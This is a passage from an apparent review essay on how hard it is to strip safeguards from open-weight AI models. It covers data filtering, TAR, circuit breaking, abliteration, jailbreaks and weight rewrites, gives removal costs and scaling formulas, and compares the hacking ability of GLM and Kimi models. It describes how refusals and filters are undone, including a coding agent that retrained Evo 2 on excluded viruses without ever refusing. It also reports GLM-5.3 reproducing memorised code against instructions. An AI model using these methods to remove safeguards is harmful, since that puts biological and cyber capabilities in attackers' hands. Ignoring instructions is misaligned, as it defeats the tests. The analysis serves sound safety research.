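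The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology, doing about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. This is the clearest advantage of filtering over TAR, although such tests could miss subtler effects of leaving out so much text.

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training, covering about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The best safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid a competing method called circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, so a business that adapts one for its own purposes probably won't weaken the safeguard by accident.

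O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 training steps is a lot, since someone who can run a hundred already has the equipment and skill to run more. They suspect that obtaining good training material would be harder, especially if it had to be dangerous rather than a harmless stand-in like theirs, but they didn't test this.

The main weakness of filtering dangerous material out of training data is that the model can still use that information when it appears in a prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of the subject, prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave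 it the text.

How much this matters is debatable. An attacker who can find the right paper can read it themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model then adds little. But finding and understanding the right paper is often the hard part. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the literature better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be a worse research assistant even with a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

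O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that learned errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because any text about biology, true or not, helped them make better guesses.

### How much of the resistance comes from ignorance

In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged this explanation of the results. They start with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If a model never trained on a set of dangerous documents, its weights contain no information about those particular documents, so the mutual information is zero. But that doesn't determine how quickly the model would learn them. A fluent Spanish speaker who has never encountered Portuguese will still learn it faster than someone who speaks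 only Finnish. The paper gives a mathematical example of a model that has no information about the forbidden task and learns it in a single step.

They then went back to the Deep Ignorance models. A model's weights can be rewritten so that it gives the same answers but learns faster or slower. SpecDef relies on this, and attackers can use it too. In a short run of 293 steps, the filtered model reached 58.5% on the questions it was training on, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9%. After such a rewrite, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A different rewrite made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any data.

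Rosati, Carbo and colleagues call the earlier resistance "simply artifacts" of how the weights were arranged, but their results don't fully support that claim. On questions the models had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some of the gap remained, although with only three runs of each it could be due to chance. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original tests, and elsewhere in the paper they limit the conclusion to "these runs and budget". They do establish that the number of steps depends on more than the missing knowledge. Guaranteeing a minimum number of steps therefore requires showing that it holds for every such rewriting of the weights, which O'Brien and colleagues did not test.

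### Which harms a filter can prevent

Filtering has worked best on specialised science, where the relevant facts are precise, come from a small share of documents, and are unlikely to be inferred from the rest of the training data. The same approach has failed with toxic language. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on data with harmful text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained with that text included. O'Brien and colleagues also tested one group of these models themselves and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning.

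They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. Being insulting or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare facts, so a filter has nothing to withhold. A model may even need to know something about abuse to recognise and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. It also means that filtering cannot replace refusal training, since a filtered model without refusals will attempt whatever someone asks and fail only where it lacks the knowledge.

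Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole areas of science or engineering out of training data has given durable results, while filtering niche scientific topics has not. A model may be able to reconstruct a niche topic from the related material that remains, which would explain the difference. But broader filtering also removes more useful knowledge, so it would not suit a model for biologists if it removed biology as a whole.

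Hacking is the hardest case, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. Attacking a program and repairing it both require understanding how the code works and where it goes wrong. A filter could remove guides to particular attacks, but much of what makes a model good at hacking comes from ordinary programming, which is one of the main things people want models for. TAR's figures for cybersecurity do not show that this problem has gone away. They come from multiple-choice questions, and the accompanying test of general knowledge left out the subjects closest to cybersecurity, where the safeguard would be most likely to damage the model's knowledge.

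### When other people run the tests

Most figures on tamper resistance so far come from the designers of each defence. When Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR, they used only the kinds of attack that the designers had said the defences could withstand. Random differences between runs could be enough to make either defence fail. Other failures came from using a different implementation of the same attack, changing its settings slightly, or rewording the test questions.

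Qi and colleagues also found that a low score on WMDP was sometimes poor evidence that a model had lost the hazardous knowledge the benchmark tests. In several cases the knowledge was still there and easy to recover. They accept that such defences may still make tampering harder for some attackers, and mainly ask designers to make narrower claims.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared ten earlier defences by counting the steps until each model scored 60% on the biology questions. At the most aggressive setting they tried, an undefended Llama took about 10 steps, TAR took 66 and the strictest Deep Ignorance model took 126. The last figure is not directly comparable with the 10,000 steps from O'Brien and colleagues, who used stricter questions and a different attack. Filtering still outlasted the earlier methods, but it took about twice as many steps as TAR to undo rather than ten times as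 many.

TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, covers refusals but not filtering. It scores each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a broken model that agrees to everything is of little use. The nine kinds of tampering include deliberate attacks and ordinary fine-tuning for harmless purposes.

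All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against each. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among the five models that other researchers had hardened, TAR was the most effective defence, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But the model with TAR scored 0.18 for general ability before any attack, compared with about 0.45 without it. Some of the drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's ability intact and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but on average it gave no protection against deliberate attacks.

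Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR again gave a small improvement on one model, from 0.85 to 0.79, and none on the other two. Four of the remaining defences made almost no difference to the two models that already had assistant training. The last two badly damaged the Llama models' abilities, and the harmful answers mostly came back anyway.

The results are better when the attack is weak. Hossain and colleagues ran a much milder attack, with few training steps and very little harmful data, and tuned two of the defences to withstand it. On one Qwen model, a defence called Booster then cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the same tuned defences were about as ineffective as before. On this evidence, a developer could honestly advertise protection against careless fine-tuning, but not against someone trying to remove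 the safeguards.

### Larger models

Almost all of this research uses models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the ones that cause most concern. Hossain and colleagues tested some larger models, but with fewer kinds of attack and fewer attempts. Under the same type of attack, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the version with 8 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the one with 8 billion. These models had only their developers' ordinary safeguards, so the tests show that size alone gives no protection, but not how a hardened model of that size would do.

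Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that methods for putting mathematically provable limits on a model's behaviour are promising in concept but have not yet been demonstrated at the scale of leading models.

Filtering raises harder questions as models grow. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each example need more thorough filtering, and there is some evidence that language models can infer facts that no single document contains. The Deep Ignorance models were small and deliberately undertrained, and could not compete with other open-weight models of their size. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues found that one version of filtering made no useful difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues take this to mean that the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. Testing filters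 is expensive, because a developer may not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

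## What removal costs and how long a safeguard lasts

A safeguard that is harder to remove lasts longer, but how much longer depends on how quickly removal gets cheaper. A developer who wants to stop people with $10,000 to spend from removing a safeguard therefore needs removal to cost well over $10,000 at release.

### A worked example

The essay on AI and biological weapons that called this field a cat-and-mouse game works through the sums. Suppose removal has to cost at least T for t years, and costs fall by a factor r each year. Then removal today must cost

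$$C = T \times r^{\,t}$$

The essay sets T at $10,000 and t at three years. It takes two rates of decline from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Computing hardware gets about 1.4 times cheaper a year for the same performance, and better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. Together, they cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

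- At r = 1.4, removal must cost $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000.
- At r = 4.2, it must cost $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $741,000.

The best tested safeguard is the data filtering of O'Brien and colleagues. By the essay's estimate, it withstood about $200 worth of fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights. It would need to withstand about 140 times that amount at the slower rate, or about 3,700 times at the faster one.

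Rearranging the formula gives the time that a safeguard lasts against a given budget:

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln r}$$

How long a safeguard lasts grows with the logarithm of the removal cost, so large improvements add only modest amounts of time. Making removal ten times as expensive adds just under seven years at the slower rate and about 19 months at the faster one. In its designers' own tests, data filtering was roughly a tenfold improvement on what came before it.

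The essay then asks whether larger models might close the gap by themselves. It assumes that the cost of removal grows as a power of model size,

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights and N is the size of the larger model. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to retrain, which is what happens when both need the same amount of text and each token costs more to process. If k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much. The table gives the k that would keep removal above $10,000 for three years, starting from the essay's $200 and from a lower estimate of $50.

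| Cost at 7 billion weights | Yearly fall in costs | k needed at 70 billion | k needed at 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.4 times | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| $200 | 4.2 times | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| $50 | 1.4 times | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| $50 | 4.2 times | 4.2 | 2.1 |

### The starting price

The $50 figure comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours of work on two high-end chips, which Maiwald and colleagues read as the total for four separate attacks. The essay's $200 is roughly the cost of all four, but an attacker needs only one. A rough count of the calculations needed for one attack also gives about ten hours on a single chip, which supports the lower figure.

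Both figures are the cost of an attack that the filtered model withstood. After that training, the model still knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered one, as The Counterfactual points out, so restoring the rest the same way would have cost more. A better attack might cost less, though. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues got past the same filter in only 126 steps, on an easier test. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, researchers retaught Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, some of what its developers had filtered out. That took less than an hour on one chip, which costs a few dollars.

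Some of this spread comes from disagreement about what counts as removal. Even so, only a very large error could turn any of these figures into $27,000.

### How fast costs fall

The slower rate may understate how quickly costs fall. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. That is a fall of about 1.8 times a year without any improvement in algorithms. At that rate, the developer in the example would need a safeguard worth about $60,000.

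The faster rate probably overstates how quickly the cost of removal falls. Epoch's figure for algorithms describes how much less computing it takes to train a new model to a given standard, and some of that progress comes from better model designs. Someone removing a safeguard has to work with the design of the model they downloaded. They can still use better training methods and better attacks, but attacks tend to improve in jumps. The cost of removing a safeguard might hold steady for two years, then mostly disappear when someone publishes a new method.

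### The ceiling set by training from scratch

The faster rate does apply to the cost of building an equivalent model without the safeguard, and nobody would pay more than that to remove the safeguard. The essay puts the cost of training Evo 2 at about $10 million. Suppose Evo 2 had a perfect safeguard, one as expensive to remove as the model was to train. At the slower rate, the cost of removal would stay above $100,000 for more than 13 years. At the faster rate, it would fall below $100,000 in a little over three years and below $10,000 in less than five.

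The ceiling is already low for small specialised models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot predicts words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest had 3 billion weights and trained on about 315 billion tokens. Training it would cost around $19,000 at the prices they use. Even a perfect safeguard would therefore keep such a model out of reach of a $10,000 budget for less than two years at the slower rate and about five months at the faster one.

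Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the performance lost to the safeguard for between $47 and $79, less than half a percent of the cost of training. Removing a safeguard may always be far cheaper than training a model, because pretraining covers everything in the data and an attacker only has to teach the model one subject.

### What happens in larger models

The essay knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with size. There are now several, all from small models.

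In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, once every 50 steps, used some of the removed documents to push the model away from predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with 1 billion weights, filtering alone took 100,000 tokens to undo, while filtering combined with the push took 2.09 million.

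Neither they nor Maiwald and colleagues report k, but their figures are enough to calculate it. The costs below cover only computing, at $4 an hour for a high-end chip.

| Safeguard | Model sizes | k | Cost of removal at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering medical documents | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.9 | Under 1 cent |
| Filtering individual medical words | 113 million to 1 billion | 1.2 | Under 1 cent |
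| Unlearning after pretraining | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.9 | Under 1 cent |
| Filtering plus suppression (DETER) | 113 million to 1 billion | 1.8 | About 4 cents |
| Filtering viral proteins | 150 million to 3 billion | 1.2 to 1.5 | $47 to $79 |

Some of these values would be high enough for a model with 700 billion weights if costs fell slowly, but none would be high enough at 70 billion. DETER has the best k, but its removal cost starts at 4 cents, so on the same trend removal would cost under $100 at 70 billion weights and a few thousand dollars at 700 billion. These estimates extend a trend from four small models to much larger ones, and the trend may not hold. For the viral proteins, k was between 0.7 and 1.2 over the last increase in size, lower than over the full range. Many of the largest open-weight models also use only part of their weights for each token, which makes retraining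 them cheaper than their size suggests.

Some of DETER's protection remained even after an attacked model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The 1-billion-weight model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, even after a much longer attack.

Larger multiples in this literature usually don't measure how much computing it takes to remove a safeguard. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report a "7000×" slowdown for a model with 1.8 billion weights, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same poor level in medicine with one seven-thousandth of the computing. This shows how little medicine the filtered model had learned, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much computing it would take to teach the model medicine afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi tried the same kind of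 filter on a slightly smaller model and undid it with less than a cent's worth of computing. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, likewise found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size, up to 5 billion weights. They gave their attacker only about half a million tokens, and expect that more would recover part of the missing ability.

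Two of these papers report opposite effects of scale, but their results are compatible. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so pretraining compute grew with roughly the square of model size. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grew roughly in proportion to model size. Both results would follow if the fine-tuning needed grows with model size raised to a power k between 1 and 2.

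### Skill, and AI agents that supply it

Computing is only part of the cost of removal, and until recently labour often cost more. If an engineer charges $100 an hour, three weeks of work costs $12,000, which already exceeds the threshold in the worked example. A safeguard that can be removed with $50 of computing could still stop most people if they had to hire that engineer.

Righetti and two colleagues tested how much of this barrier is left. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. James Black, one of the three, had previously spent several weeks with colleagues partly reversing that exclusion. Over a weekend in March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, set out to repeat the work with a commercial coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. The project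 cost about $760, and the agent did most of the work, including assembling the data. It never refused or asked what the project was for.

The comparison with Black's several weeks is not quite fair, because another group had since published code that made the task easier. The model got clearly better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. The agent also made mistakes, and after a restart it repeated one it had already fixed. So the experiment is good evidence that an agent can stand in for a biologist, but weaker evidence that it can stand in for an engineer. Righetti and colleagues think the experiment added little risk, since other public models already outperform the retrained one.

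Still, $760 for a weekend is much less than several weeks of an expert's time, and such savings do not come at a steady yearly rate. A single new generation of agents could remove most of the need for expertise. Righetti and colleagues think agents may also soon automate the small adjustments that broke TAR and RepNoise.

Data may remain a major expense for longer than computing, because cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of collecting it. The training runs behind AlphaFold 2 cost perhaps $1 million, but the public database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. All the prices above assume that the attacker already has the missing data, which is reasonable for viral proteins because most of that data is public.

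It is less clear whether attackers need the exact material. Maiwald and colleagues found that, in most cases, their models had to train on a family of viruses to predict it well. The Princeton researchers found that Evo 2 could learn about an excluded type of virus from its relatives. Both findings could be true if the relatives were close enough. In that case, withholding data would work only if it covered whole families.

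### One publisher is enough

So far, T has been a single attacker's budget. But an attacker who removes a safeguard can publish the altered model, and everyone else then only needs to download it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, even though OpenAI had delayed the model for extra safety tests.

T should therefore be the budget of the best-funded person or organisation willing to publish an altered copy. That publisher need not intend any harm and could be a hobbyist who dislikes refusals or a company looking for customers. Users could also share the expense, since $27,000 split among 10,000 people is less than $3 each. Three years of protection against a company willing to spend $1 million would require, at the slower rate, a safeguard that costs $2.7 million to remove, and at the faster rate,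 one that costs $74 million. The second figure is about seven times what Evo 2 cost to train, so no safeguard on that model could meet it.

Redistribution depends on someone being willing to share the altered model. A government that restored a model's knowledge of weapons would have good reasons not to share it. Maiwald and colleagues undid their own filter but withheld the models, the data and the fine-tuning code because of the risk. People who publish models without refusals are easy to find, but few hobbyists have much use for the virology that a filter removes. Redistribution is therefore likely to defeat refusal training sooner than it defeats filtering, even where the computing costs are similar.

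Know-how spreads as well, and it can lower the cost of removal without anyone publishing an altered model. Lukosiute could do the work in a weekend partly because other researchers had published their code for a different purpose.

### The comparison with copy protection

Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft made a similar argument about films, music and software in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share digital content, including file-sharing networks and copied CDs. They assumed that some users, possibly experts, will defeat any copy protection, that people will copy whatever interests them, and that fast connections will carry the copies. If so, a protection that stops 99.9% of customers achieves very little, because the remaining 0.1% can supply everyone else.

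Refusal training works much like copy protection on a film disc. The film has to be on the disc for paying customers to watch it, so the protection can only lock up something they already have. Refusal training likewise leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. A model trained on filtered data has little of that knowledge to unlock, so the first person to "crack" it has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

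Anyone can also see within a minute whether a pirated film is the right one, but a novice asking a modified model about chemistry can't tell whether it has lost some of its ability or is giving confident wrong answers. Russinovich's defence, which produces plausible wrong answers, relies on this. A publisher with a good reputation could overcome the problem by testing the model before releasing it, but testing costs more than removing the refusals.

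The two industries also need different things from a delay. A film studio earns much of its money soon after release and can tolerate some piracy as long as most people pay, so copy protection that only inconveniences people may be enough. For the worst kinds of misuse, the main worry is people who won't give up because of a little inconvenience, and a delay is useful mainly if others spend it preparing.

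## How much harm removal adds

Removing a safeguard does damage only if the altered model helps someone do harm they couldn't have done without it. A dishonest employee can copy a sick note from a template, so a model that agrees to forge one adds almost no harm. A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and sources.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues judge open models by how much harm they add. They ask anyone who warns of a danger to specify the threat, say how much of it already exists and how well current defences work against it, and give evidence of what the open model adds. They applied this test to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse and found most of the analyses incomplete.

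### Capability, refusals and alternatives

For a given harmful task, let K be how much help a model can give once someone has removed its refusals, and S how much it gives as released. Let E be the most help the same person could get elsewhere, whether from a search engine, a knowledgeable friend or another AI model. Removing the safeguards then adds

$$\max\big(0,\; K - \max(S, E)\big)$$

while publishing the weights in the first place adds

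$$\max(0,\; K - E)$$

Nobody can measure help on a single scale, so these are only a way to distinguish the quantities. If a model hardly refuses anything, S is close to K and removing its safeguards adds little, even though releasing the model may have added a great deal.

E differs from person to person, since a state agency has far more experts to ask than a teenager does. It also rises over time. Once a capable model without refusals is public, a second model of equal ability adds nothing by this test, even if both are dangerous. Each release in a long series could therefore look harmless next to the one before.

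### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure the difference between K and S. Ideally, experts would have graded a model's answers to realistic dangerous questions, but the researchers knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be a security risk. They used two substitutes. The first was accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's designers also used. The second was compliance, the share of openly harmful questions that a model answers. To measure it, they wrote 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

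Multiplying the two gives what they call effective dangerous capability. If a is accuracy and c is compliance, with 0 for the released model and 1 for the modified one, the safety gap is

$$G = a_1 c_1 - a_0 c_0$$

Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removal barely changed it. Compliance with harmful requests was typically below 5% before removal and as high as 95% afterwards. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in every model, accuracy multiplied by compliance would increase by about 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.77 for the largest.

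Most of the released models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. A developer who tested only the released versions would see no sign that the larger ones were more dangerous.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. A model with no relevant knowledge that answered every question would still score 0.25 by guessing, or 0.46 in biology by always picking the longest answer, so the smallest Llama may have very little knowledge of biology. In that case, the real gap grows faster with model size than the figures show. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models may also do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP, in which case the measure would exaggerate the danger. They studied two families of models, both with ordinary refusal training, and had to use a compressed copy of the largest Llama.

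Removal can also damage a model, which lowers K. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. This drop did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. But the loss was smaller in larger models, and abliteration caused almost none.

Abliteration can also have subtler side effects. When forecasting 60 shares on the Warsaw stock exchange, abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model were about 12 and 7 percentage points more optimistic than the originals, respectively, although the task involved nothing either model would refuse. Someone who runs such a model as an agent may get worse judgement along with fewer refusals, but that is weak protection for everyone else.

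### What the refusals on recent models withhold

Most of the recent testing concerns hacking, particularly exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It covers three open-weight models that Chinese developers released in 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of a set of 30 clearly malicious requests, even when testers wrapped them in published jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires a model to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. These tasks state no malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused one.

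Attackers don't need to say that they are attackers, so GLM-5.2's refusals withheld almost no help with this kind of work. Removing the refusals would therefore add almost nothing.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI did see GLM-5.2 refuse some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the US models it tested did, so removing the refusals probably still adds some harm in biology. CAISI did not test any version with the refusals removed and describes its results as a lower bound.

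In a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3's safeguards similarly did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks, and it has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But the security company Irregular found nothing to contradict it. The officially released version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec,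 2026).

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200. On this evidence, many attackers would have no reason to spend the money.

### Requests connected with terrorism

Models withhold more when a request is plainly about violence. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a pilot benchmark on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The benchmark graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorist activity. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

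The sample included two models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them.

Two models are too few for a general estimate of what removal adds. The testers also asked each question only once, with no follow-up, no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. Real users usually try again, so the pilot underestimates how much help the unmodified models give and overstates what removal adds. Changing only the stated reason for a request, from openly harmful to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. An attacker who falsely claims to be a researcher can therefore get some of the extra compliance that removal provides without changing the weights.

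A model can also comply with every request and still give wrong answers, so compliance doesn't guarantee useful help. The pilot tried to measure E, which is rare. The testers ran equivalent web searches and graded how far each response went beyond them. About a third of responses gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public sources at least once. That is a low bar, since one such answer was enough for a model to count, and attackers have alternatives other than web search.

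### How capable the models are

If refusals block so little help with hacking, the risk depends mainly on what the models can do and what else is available. Different testers produced the results below and scored them differently, so they can be compared only within each row.

| Model | Test | Result | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench, share of milestones towards an exploit | 21.4% | Claude Mythos Preview 57.2% | CAISI |
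| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, same measure | 32% | GLM-5.2 24% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, attacker can run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | Most capable models, 20 of 41 on average | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | Step 17 on average | GLM-5.2 step 11, most capable US models step 28.5 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview 56 of 410 | Vonk, reporting Anthropic's tests |
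| GLM-5.3 | Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview 6%, GLM-5.2 0% | Vonk, reporting Anthropic's tests |
| GLM-5.3 | Multistage attack scenarios | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model | Pogorelec |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. The difference between 50 and 56 in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance, so on the hardest part of this benchmark, a model that anyone can download did about as well as one that its developer had thought too dangerous to release publicly.

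GLM-5.3 came about ten weeks after GLM-5.2. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

In an Anthropic test that was closer to real work, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a local copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Skill and time used to limit who could do this, so the human time saved may matter more than the benchmark score.

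The test conditions make the models look more capable in some ways than they would be against a real company network. The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the target. Kimi K3 completed that route in one attempt out of ten.

Another problem is that models may remember the code they are tested on. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined, code the model remembered from training contributed to the result, according to Pogorelec. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. Closed models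 also rely on memorised code, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between open and closed models.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An attacker's main alternative to a strong open-weight model is a closed one. The frontier lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and its appearing in an open-weight one. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates it at four to seven months for hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

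AISI measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model whose results it matches and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. In most of 2025, it measured a lag of six to ten months.

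It cautioned that these results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's much larger jump in April. On Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on exploits within about five months. Other measures put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates its lag from Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), published when Z.ai announced a two-week delay before releasing the weights, cites a benchmark of known flaws on which GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

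The lag thus depends heavily on the test, and no single estimate is very reliable. All of these estimates are under a year.

During the lag, the strongest capabilities exist only behind a company's safeguards, which do not always hold. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another safety nonprofit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. To the extent that an attacker can get the same help from a jailbroken closed model, an open-weight model adds less harm. But the company can fix a jailbreak once it finds it, so the attacker may lose that help partway through an attack.

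Open-weight models also offer attackers advantages that a comparison of capability leaves out, including lower prices. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated network at about $85 for either of the two Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Claude run.

The other is privacy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model doesn't have to be the best at exploits to change it. Groups could use private AI agents for many parts of an operation, from breaking into a network to staying there undetected. If Saxe is right, exploit-writing benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and a model well behind the frontier may add more risk than its scores suggest.

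Defenders also benefit from the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different defenders, because Hugging Face, a technology company, has staff who can run a large model in an emergency and most hospitals do not.

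### Documented harm

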